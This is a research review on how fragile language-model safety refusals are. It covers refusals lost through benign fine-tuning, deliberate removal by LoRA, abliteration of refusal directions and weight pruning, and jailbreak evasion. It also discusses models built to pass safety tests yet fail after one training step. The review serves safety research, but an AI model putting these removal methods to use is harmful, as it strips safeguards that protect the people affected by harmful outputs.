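Most people who fine-tune a model want it to answer customers' questions or write better code, and their data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues tested such data with Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. With Dolly, the rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. These increases are much smaller than those caused by ten harmful examples, even though Alpaca and Dolly each contain thousands of examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and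 Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that the model they deploy has become less safe.

Accidental loss of refusals matters more than deliberate removal to the argument that safety training is shallow because it is easy to remove. If refusals disappear under training that didn't target them, they look fragile, and it is more plausible that other changes would remove them too.

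*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) seems to be strong evidence for this. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. Additional safety training beforehand on 10,000 examples of refusals reduced Llama's rate to zero, but the same 100 ordinary examples then raised it to 59.6%.

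The Llama model's MMLU score also fell, from 68.6% to 55.0%, after the 100 examples. Guo and colleagues describe this loss of general ability as comparatively mild, but a drop of nearly 14 points suggests that the training damaged much of what the model had learned. Qwen provides better evidence, because its MMLU score fell by only 4.6 points while its refusals collapsed almost as badly.

The outcome also depended on the training method. The runs above adjusted every weight. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same number of examples, the attack success rate was 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, both lower than before the training. With 5,000 examples, it reached 44.8% for Llama but only 9.1% for Qwen. Because LoRA and its variants are common in practice, many people who adapt a model on a small set of ordinary data may lose few or none of its refusals.

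Lermen and Rogers-Smith also used LoRA, and they removed nearly all of Llama 2's refusals. So although LoRA largely protects refusals when a model is fine-tuned on a small amount of harmless data, it doesn't protect them from deliberate removal.

### What predicts the loss

How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends heavily on whether the training examples work against refusal, and harmless examples can do so without anyone noticing. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* and several other papers offer competing explanations, but an October 2026 experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* isolates this factor well. The paper describes rewriting the questions in 100 Alpaca examples to make Llama 3.1 8B more likely to refuse them, while keeping the original harmless answers. The model initially refused 6% of the mildest rewrites and 88% of the strongest. The more likely it was to refuse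 the rewritten questions, the more safety it lost by learning to answer them. Training on the original questions, also with LoRA, left its safety score almost unchanged (1.00, against 1.01 before). The model would have answered those questions anyway, so learning the answers did little to weaken its refusals.

This helps explain why ordinary data sets differ so much in their effects. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics problems caused a substantial loss of safety, though less than training on harmful data. Models have little reason to refuse arithmetic, so training against refusals cannot be the only cause.

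Similarity between the safety data and the fine-tuning data also affects how well refusals survive. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compares versions of Llama 2 whose safety examples resembled the later training data to different degrees. After fine-tuning, the versions with the most similar examples had attack success rates up to 10.33% higher. Similarity within the fine-tuning data mattered too. Training on 100 harmless Alpaca questions of the same type produced a harmfulness score of 56%, against 75% for 100 explicitly harmful examples. The researchers attribute this to the model overfitting to one narrow kind of text.

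Guo and colleagues tested a related theory that a few unusual examples cause most of the loss of refusals because their gradients conflict with safety. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict weakened refusals less than fine-tuning on random examples did, but the attack success rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for the random examples.

Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps generally did more harm to safety, and *DataRx* (2026) reports that they also tended to produce better accuracy on the target task. Someone who tunes a model for accuracy alone may therefore choose the settings that reduce safety the most. Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models in that study, lost substantial safety even with small steps. Theoretical work in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise suggests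 that the loss depends on the similarity of the data and on how sensitive the original model is to small changes in its weights.

Testing a model before fine-tuning may not reveal that sensitivity. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built models that passed standard safety tests but answered harmful requests after a single gradient step on ordinary Alpaca data. These models are artificial, so we can't use them to estimate how often the problem arises by itself. But the result shows that two models can give equally safe replies before fine-tuning and differ greatly in how easily those replies change.

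### What "cheap" measures

The experiments measure several different resources used to remove refusals, and a method that uses less of one may use more of another. The argument from easy removal combines them into a single measure.

Qi and colleagues used only ten examples with answers, the fewest in these studies, while developers' safety training uses thousands or millions. Volkov's runs took minutes, but he trained on sets of about 5,000 and 18,000 question-and-answer pairs. Russinovich and colleagues needed just one request, but the model had to generate many answers to it and another model had to grade them, so a smaller data set does not always mean less computation.

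The comparison with the developer's data is also less informative than it looks, because developers may use far more examples than refusals require. Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rates of their Llama and Qwen models from 6% or 7% to zero with 256 additional safety examples. Those models had already been through their developers' safety training, so a model with no such training might need more than 256, but the result suggests that the last part of a model's safety takes few examples to add, as well as to remove.

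The deliberate removals cost from less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to less than $200 for Llama 2 70B. None of these studies gives a dollar figure for what developers spent on safety training. Volkov notes that Meta hires hundreds of people to assess replies for its safety training, and Qi and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to alignment, though that pledge covered research in general and not the training of any one model. Safety training therefore probably costs far more than removing it, but these facts aren't enough to calculate a ratio. The cost of removal also excludes pretraining, which somebody else has already paid for.

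Only the first person to remove the refusals may need skill. Volkov's training produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can attach to their own copies of Llama 3 without repeating or understanding the training. When fine-tuning removes refusals by accident, nobody needs to know how to remove them, and a lack of skill at fine-tuning may make the loss worse.

Access makes the largest difference. Someone who holds a model's weights can try as many methods as they like. A company that fine-tunes a private model for its customers can inspect their data, add safety examples, test the result and refuse to release it. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies 23.0% of the time after training, instead of 91.8%. This is still far above the original 1.8%, but it shows that how hard it is to remove a given model's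 refusals depends partly on who controls the training. As CTC Sentinel points out, the developer of a private model can also see who is using it and withdraw it later.

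## How many dimensions refusal occupies

Deleting one direction, or training on one request, can weaken refusals of many kinds. The argument from low cost takes this as a sign that safety occupies few dimensions. But researchers use "low-dimensional" for three different quantities:

- **Information:** the number of directions that carry information about whether and why a model will refuse.
- **Control:** the number of directions someone has to change to make the model refuse or stop refusing.
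- **Rank:** the number of independent directions in the change that training made to the model's weights.

### An alarm with three sensors

A building might have a smoke sensor, a heat sensor and a gas sensor, all wired to one switch. The switch adds the three readings and sounds an alarm if the total exceeds 5. Smoke produces the readings (6, 0, 0), overheating produces (0, 6, 0) and a gas leak produces (0, 0, 6).

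The readings carry information in three dimensions, because they show which danger is present. The alarm depends only on their total, which corresponds to the single direction *w* = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Deleting *w* from the smoke readings subtracts 2 from each and leaves (4, −2, −2). The total is now zero, so the alarm stays silent, but the readings still differ from those for heat or gas.

The rank of a weight change is separate from the number of dimensions refusal occupies. If training adds a matrix Δ*W* to a weight matrix, the output for an input *x* changes by Δ*W x*, and the rank of Δ*W* is the number of independent directions these changes can take. If an installer doubled all three of the alarm's readings, the change would have rank three, but the alarm would still depend on a single total.

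### Different refusals have different directions

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons. Some sets involve crime or hate speech. In others, the user asks for professional advice, asks for something the model can't do, treats the model as human or leaves out necessary information. One set contains harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. The researchers computed a difference in means for each set in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

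In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of the 11 refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. If refusal had only one representation, the directions would nearly coincide. The directions for refusals based on safety or policy were more similar to one another than to those for refusals based on a lack of ability or information. Some of the variation may come from the topics of the requests rather than the reasons for refusing them.

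In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions without sorting requests into types. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and measured how the training shifted its activations. They then split the shift into perpendicular components, ordered by size.

In later layers, the largest component predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to particular features of a prompt. At layer 14, for instance, one responded to words that signal fictional framing, such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another responded to the name of a chatbot that the prompt told the model to impersonate. Pan and colleagues traced how much each component contributed to the largest component at layer 25. For one example prompt, the largest component at layer 14 contributed 0.517 and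 the impersonation component 0.094, while the fictional framing component contributed −0.108, which counted against refusal.

The number of components also varied with depth. After training on examples of good replies, a single component accounted for most of the shift in the first ten layers. The number then peaked around layer 20 and fell to one at the last layer. After training on preference comparisons, the number kept rising through the last layer. These counts cover only what the extra training changed, not what the model could already represent, such as whether a text is toxic.

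### One direction is enough to control safety refusals

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions needed to reliably cause the behaviour by adding to the activations and reliably suppress it by deletion. Control should be weaker with fewer dimensions and improve little with more. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent.

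They tested one, two, three and five dimensions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction caused refusal almost as well as five, and one was enough to suppress it. In the Qwen model, deleting three or more directions began to make the replies incoherent. These results agree with those of Arditi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also found that different statistical methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well, so any one of several directions is enough.

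Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole regions of such directions. They searched for cones, which consist of every combination

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

where the *b*s are perpendicular directions and the *λ*s are zero or positive, but not all zero. Every direction in a refusal cone should cause refusal when added and suppress it when deleted. To check this, the researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and deleted them one at a time.

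The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models. The researchers suggest that larger models have room for more directions that control refusal because their activation vectors are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one).

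Each direction in a five-dimensional cone works by itself, so nobody has to delete all five. To see how this is possible, suppose a large fire gives the alarm's sensors readings of (2, 2, 2), for a total of 6. Deleting any one reading leaves 4, which is too low to sound the alarm. Deleting any one of three perpendicular directions is therefore enough to silence the alarm, even though it depends on a single total.

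The cones alone also don't show whether a model has several refusal mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions could be successive steps in one mechanism, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one direction could weaken another, perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore searched for pairs in which deleting either direction left the other just as strong at every layer they tracked. They found several directions that were independent in this sense, though each new one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together produced more harmful answers, and deleting four produced more than deleting the usual difference-in-means direction. This is better evidence of several mechanisms than the cones are. The researchers used the same target replies to find all the directions, which may have kept them from finding more distinct ones.

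The choice of direction also affects side effects. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting their direction, the difference in means, lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimization reduced this loss by 40% on average. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with an optimized direction and to 52.8 with the difference in means. A good part of the loss therefore seems to come from other things that the difference in means captures, rather than from the removal of refusals.

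### Why different directions have the same effect

Joad and colleagues tested whether their 11 directions differed in effect as well as in orientation. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that each original model refused 50% of each group. They then added each direction in turn.

In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and at least 93% for harmless ones. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction from incomplete requests, which raised the two rates to only 65% and 70% in Llama and left them at 50% and 47% in Qwen.

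Refusal rates this close to 100% could hide differences between the directions, but Joad and colleagues also tried adding each direction more weakly. They report that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together whichever direction they used. Most of the directions for refusals unrelated to safety had to be added somewhat more strongly to produce the same refusal rates.

The replies differed mainly in style. When the direction came from requests that treat the model as human, its refusals stressed that it was not human. When the direction came from incomplete requests, the model tersely expressed confusion.

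The alarm again suggests why. Adding *α* units of a direction *r* moves the activation along *w* by

*α*(*r*·*w*)

Any direction that has a positive dot product with *w* will therefore sound the alarm if *α* is large enough. Raising any one of the smoke, heat or gas readings by 6 has the same effect, even though the three directions are perpendicular. Similarly, distinct refusal directions can each cause refusal as long as they share a component that the rest of the model responds to.

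Joad and colleagues found signs of such a component with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, and more were active in only one or a few kinds. Adding a direction built from ten features again raised both rates of refusal together in most cases, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

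### What survives deletion

Deletion depends more on the choice of direction. If *r* has length one, deleting it changes an activation's position along *w* by

−(*r*·*x*)(*r*·*w*)

This can be small even when *r* overlaps with *w*, because it also depends on how far the activation *x* lies along *r*. Deleting the smoke direction stops the alarm from responding to smoke, but it still responds to heat and gas.

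Joad and colleagues deleted the direction computed from safety refusals, and the models' refusals on safety grounds collapsed. The models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. The researchers then computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 sets and tested it on a common pool. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused.

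| Model | After deleting the general safety direction | After deleting the best of the 11 directions | After deleting the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the other test, so it is uncertain how much worse that direction is. But the mixed direction did best in all three models, as we would expect from the alarm example. The average of the smoke, heat and gas readings is (2, 2, 2), which points along *w*. Averaging over many kinds of refusal may similarly cancel what is specific to each and leave what they share. With the mixed direction, the models still refused between 13% and 31% of the requests.

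Wang and colleagues found a kind of refusal that was harder to delete. They instructed models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Deleting the directions for safety refusals did little to stop these refusals. Deleting directions computed from examples of general refusals did not work reliably either, even five at a time. It was ineffective in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but made many replies incoherent. The researchers suggest that in Qwen these directions overlap with ones that support the model's general abilities. They tested only two fairly small models, and a better method might still find a small set of directions that works.

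When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse only harmful requests, deleting one safety direction still suppressed the refusals. Llama 2's default prompt, however, prevented many harmful answers after the same kind of edit, so the effect of instructions seems to depend on the model and on the instructions themselves.

### Whether the weights have a separate part for safety

Claims that safety is "sparse" or "low-rank" often concern a model's weights rather than its activations. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of Llama 2's weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%,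 compared with 58% originally. The researchers counted any reply without typical refusal phrases as a successful attack.

Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or independent components, of the weight matrices produced similar results. That is only about 2.5%, but it can still mean dozens of components in each matrix. The number of ranks whose removal disables refusals may also differ from the rank of the change that taught the model to refuse.

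These weights also don't contain everything that refusals depend on. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Alpaca examples. With 67% of all weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 examples still raised the attack success rate to 89%, compared with 94% when none were frozen. They think fine-tuning may create new routes around the original safety mechanism.

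In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute that safety has a region of its own. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the aligned weights and took the largest directions of the difference as the candidate region. They then trained the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. If the region were specific to safety, the harmful training should have changed it more than the mathematics training did, but the changes from both kinds of training were spread evenly. When the researchers kept only the part of each change within the region, the gain in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness both tended to be larger than when they used random directions.

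The researchers also trained on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. Removing the candidate directions from the change this training produced reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. The same pattern appeared in models trained specifically for safety, so the other skills taught by ordinary post-training do not fully explain it.

Wei and colleagues found some of the same overlap. When they removed the single component that mattered most for safety, without first separating it from those needed for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. To isolate weights that mattered mainly for safety, they had to exclude the ones that ordinary tasks relied on.

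Ponkshe and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about activations, because those from harmful and harmless prompts vary along largely the same directions. A refusal direction could still exist, since two groups of activations can vary in the same ways but have different averages along one line, which is what a difference in means detects. Wei and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, a linear classifier applied to any one of more than half the attention heads (small components within each layer) could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. The overlap is evidence against a region that serves safety alone, but a direction can control refusal even if it also serves other purposes.

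### What the first premise can claim

The evidence supports the premise that safety occupies few dimensions only as a claim about how refusals can be controlled. In most of the open-weight chat models that researchers have examined, changing one well-chosen direction is enough to turn most safety refusals on or off. But the information behind those refusals occupies more dimensions, several different directions can each have this effect, and some refusals made for reasons other than safety remain after the change.

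The fact that one direction controls refusal does not show how large a change training had to make to the model, so it does not establish that safety is easy to instil. Lermen and Rogers-Smith removed refusals with LoRA, which makes only low-rank changes to the weights. Instilling refusal may require a larger change, because the model has to connect many kinds of harmful request to that direction, unless pretraining has already made most of those connections.

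## Which is removed: refusing, recognizing harm, or having values

Whether deleting the refusal direction removes a model's alignment depends on what "alignment" means. The word can refer to any of the following:

- **Declining:** the model turns a request down.
- **Recognizing harm:** the model's activations for harmful requests differ consistently from those for harmless ones.
- **Being moved by harm:** the model is less likely to do something because it would hurt somebody.

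Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's letters without leaving a trace. A model may decline because the request resembles others it learned to decline, or it may represent the harm to the neighbour and help anyway. If the harm affects what the model does, it might decline, warn the user, or suggest talking to the neighbour. If such a model were sorting a household's post as an automated assistant, it would leave the neighbour's letters sealed even if nobody had mentioned them.

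Researchers can count refusals and look for harm recognition in the activations. Testing whether harm influences a model's choices is much harder, because they have to examine those choices across many situations, including ones where refusing is not an option.

### Early evidence that training leaves capabilities in place

Research from 2024 already suggested that safety training changes a model's behavior more than its capabilities. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined how preference training reduces toxic language and found that the model kept the toxic capability but learned to bypass it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) used a synthetic setting to study how safety training separates the activations of safe and unsafe inputs, and how jailbreaks evade that separation.

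These studies left open whether a model still recognizes harm once it stops refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work often assumed the refusal direction also represents harmfulness. If it does, deleting the direction would make a model mistake harmful requests for harmless ones. They tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

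### Where harm and refusal appear in the prompt

A chat model's template adds special markers after the user's message to show that the model's reply comes next. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of these markers. The model has processed the whole instruction by both points.

When the researchers left out the markers, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms only as the model processes the markers.

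Ordinary requests can't show whether a position represents harm or refusal, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the models' mistakes. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused (*μ*ᵣ) and of harmless requests that it accepted (*μ*ₐ). They then scored the activation *h* of each mistake by its cosine similarity to the two averages:

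*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*ᵣ) − cos(*h*, *μ*ₐ)

A positive score means the request the model handled wrongly lies closer to the refused harmful requests. If a position represents harm, harmful requests that the model accepted should score above zero, and harmless requests that it refused should score below zero. If the position represents refusal, the signs should be reversed.

| Mistake | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
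|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

On average, the mistakes clustered by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the refusal pattern appeared only in later layers.

The difference in means at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. Its average cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests raised Llama 3's refusal rate to 94% at the best layer, but the effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The researchers suggest that the harm signal influences whether a model refuses, but is not always enough to cause a refusal.

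Harmfulness directions also varied more by topic than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. This is consistent with the model using a largely shared mechanism to refuse harms that it detects in partly separate ways.

### A question that reverses the usual reply

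Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals does not show whether they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues solved this by asking the model after each request whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that recognizes harm therefore has to answer with a word it would normally use to comply.

They then changed the activations and observed the answers. The table gives the general pattern in Qwen2.

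| Request | Change to the activations | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly |

Changing the harmfulness direction reversed the model's judgement of the request, while changing the refusal direction left it unchanged, as we would expect if the model can stop refusing and still recognize harm.

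The last row is the closest to abliteration, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting the refusal direction also tended to make the model answer "Certainly" about harmless requests. The subtraction may simply make agreeable words more likely, in which case the model would answer "Certainly" about a harmful request whether or not it still recognized the harm. The results for the harmfulness direction don't have this problem, because adding that direction moved answers towards "Certainly" on a question where a push towards refusal would have produced "No".

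A later attempt to reproduce the harmfulness result produced better causal evidence for Qwen than for Llama. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers. It initially reversed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but none in a stricter test that compared it with a random direction of the same strength.

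### Whether recognition survives when refusal fails

Zhao and colleagues also scored jailbreak requests that the models had not refused. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Others rephrased requests persuasively and sometimes lowered the harm signal too, so the model may not have recognized those requests as harmful.

Fine-tuning the models on 50 to 400 harmful examples made them accept harmful requests but barely changed the harm signal. So when Gemma 3 12B gave milder ratings after Russinovich and colleagues trained it on a single prompt, the training may have changed only how it describes requests, though their model and training method were different.

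However, the harm signal does not reliably identify every harmful request. When Zhao and colleagues used it as a detector, it identified 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may therefore have accepted many of these requests because they failed to recognize the harm. On a separate collection of harmful text, the Qwen2 detector caught between 20% and 51% of examples across categories. Adding a few examples from that collection to the detector raised the range to between 83% and 95%. The model evidently represented much of this harm, but in a way that the detector's original examples did not capture.

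None of these tests used a model with its refusal direction deleted. Reblitz-Richardson did use one, and measured moral judgement before and after the deletion.

### Moral judgement after the edit

Reblitz-Richardson worked mainly with OLMo 3 7B, whose developer publishes copies saved throughout training. He looked for directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text, using short stories, fables and everyday moral judgements. After the first 1,000 steps of pretraining, these directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to their form at the end of pretraining. Post-training then rotated them by about 40 degrees, but a simple classifier still identified moral content perfectly in his test data.

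The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have built most of it. At least in this model, the results fit Millidge's claim about how much pretraining teaches a model about human values.

Deleting OLMo's refusal direction reduced its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its accuracy on moral judgements fell only slightly, from 75% to 73%. But OLMo refused only a quarter of the test requests before the edit, so it may not be typical of models with stronger safety training.

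Reblitz-Richardson also examined what information OLMo's refusals depend on. He took pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly, and copied parts of the activations from one request to the other. Copying only the part along 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement signal, but 24% of the effect on its refusal signal. He concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and only a little on the model's wider moral knowledge. He used only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the difference included zero.

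In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying the moral part of the activations reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so refusal and judgement appear to use much of the same information. Deleting the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while deleting random directions left it at about 74.7%. So an edit that removes only refusals from one model can damage moral judgement in another.

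A moral judgement test is also limited because a model can choose the right verdict without acting on it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) show that a model can refuse a question in one format and answer it correctly in another. They gave unedited Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The models refused many of the questions when they had to write an answer, but almost none when they had to choose from four options. With four options, they chose correctly about as often on the questions they usually refused in written form as on those they never refused.

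In Llama, activations were also much less similar to the refusal direction for multiple-choice questions (about 0.035) than for written answers (0.11 to 0.12). When the researchers disabled ten small components that help the model choose a letter, the estimated probability that it would begin a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Multiple-choice questions therefore seem to keep refusal from forming. An edit could change how a model treats people without changing its score on a multiple-choice ethics test.

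### Warnings, omissions and honesty

Removing refusals can have a legitimate purpose. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to translate and summarize rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes. Models sometimes refuse this work or add warnings. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) turned 100 passages from public rulings into 5,200 test requests in four languages. They then deleted refusal directions from Llama 3.3 70B and compared the modified model with the original.

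| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on court texts | 6.8% | 0% |
| Added warnings on court texts | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Summaries that softened or omitted explicit details | 12.3% | 3.7% |
| Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 64.4 |

The rise in harmful answers was measured on a standard benchmark, not on the court texts. It shows that an edit intended for a narrow, lawful use also made the model more willing to help with unrelated harmful requests. Another edited version of the same model, published by someone else, answered 82.5% of those requests.

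The results on honesty are mixed. The edited model's TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, about twice the largest drop that Arditi and colleagues reported for their main models. But the edited model omitted fewer details when summarizing crimes. The researchers read some of the summaries and found cases where it kept crucial facts about an offence that the original model had left out. They give little weight to the size of this improvement because it comes from a single automatic judge. Their judges also agreed only moderately on what counts as softening (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the two models wrote summaries of different lengths.

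Neither measure shows whether the edited model became more or less willing to deceive. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats misconceptions, and a model may soften a summary because it learned to avoid explicit language. To test honesty directly, researchers would have to give the model a reason to say something that its activations represent as false.

The edited model never refused a court text, but it still added about two thirds as many warnings as before the edit, so something about the content continued to affect its replies. The model may still have been responding to harm, or the warnings may be a habit of wording that the edit didn't remove.

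*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar remnant in Gemma 2 9B. Deleting parts of the refusal direction often turned refusals into deflections, in which the model changed the subject or the framing without openly declining. In one test, the unmodified model refused every harmful request. After a partial deletion, it refused 75%, deflected 15% and did neither for 10%. A complete deletion might remove the deflections too.

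### Decisions with nothing to refuse

If abliteration removes only refusals, it should make no difference on a task that a model never refuses. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* with stock market predictions. Four models read the same analysts' reports and debate about a company, then predicted whether its shares would rise or fall in the coming week. Each model made five predictions per company per week, for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. None of the 21,600 responses was a refusal.

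The edited models were more optimistic. The edited Gemma 4 26B predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen3 30B did so 7.4 points more often. The difference appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so the rising market doesn't explain it. The edited models also didn't predict better than the originals.

Both edited models also used fewer hedging words when they described the weaknesses of their predictions. But stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. A general loss of inhibition would probably have made both models more confident.

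Fafuła took unusual care to rule out other causes. He found that one edited model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. However, the same person had edited both models, and all the decisions concerned one task in one language. He also can't tell whether the models became more optimistic about shares or more positive about everything.

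These results show that abliteration can alter decisions unrelated to refusal. Optimism about shares is not a moral value, and the results give no reason to think that the edited models cared less about people.

### Whether the model lost a gate or its values

On the more hopeful reading of these studies, abliteration removes refusal but leaves the model's concept of harm intact. Pretraining gave the model that concept, post-training connected part of it to refusal, and the edit cut the connection. OLMo's moral judgements support this account, as does the harm signal that persisted through fine-tuning. On this view, safety training was too narrow, but the concept it drew on was sound. Reblitz-Richardson proposes training refusal to draw on more of a model's moral representations, though he leaves open whether this would make refusals any deeper.

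The reply is that knowledge of harm isn't alignment unless it guides action. Even a swindler needs to know what his victims would object to. If a model's representation of harm affects its behavior only through refusals, and the model helps once they are removed, the representation was never a value in the sense that matters for safety. Soares and Yudkowsky make the same objection about a concept of goodness.

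Andrew Yoon compares ablated models to "sociopaths", who in the everyday sense of the word know that an act is wrong but don't care. The comparison fits OLMo fairly well, since the model stopped refusing but could still judge right from wrong. It fits Llama 3.1 less well, because the edit also damaged that model's moral judgement. The warnings in the court texts suggest that a model without refusals may still respond to disturbing content in other ways.

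The word also suggests someone who harms others for his own ends. The ablated models in these studies gave harmful answers to harmful requests, but none of the studies tested whether such models do harm that nobody asked for. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code come closer to fitting the word, because they sometimes gave malicious advice in response to innocent questions.

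The comparison also assumes that the edit made the model less caring. If harm affected the original model's behavior only by making it decline requests, the model was no more caring before the edit. Refusals alone can't show whether it cared, even when they respond to reasons. In a small test on GPT-OSS 20B, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into that reasoning. Arguments that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests he tried, and arguments that a request was acceptable made it answer six of ten harmful ones (five when he repeated the test). The model's refusals depended on its reasoning about harm, but the test didn't examine what the model would do when it had no request to refuse.

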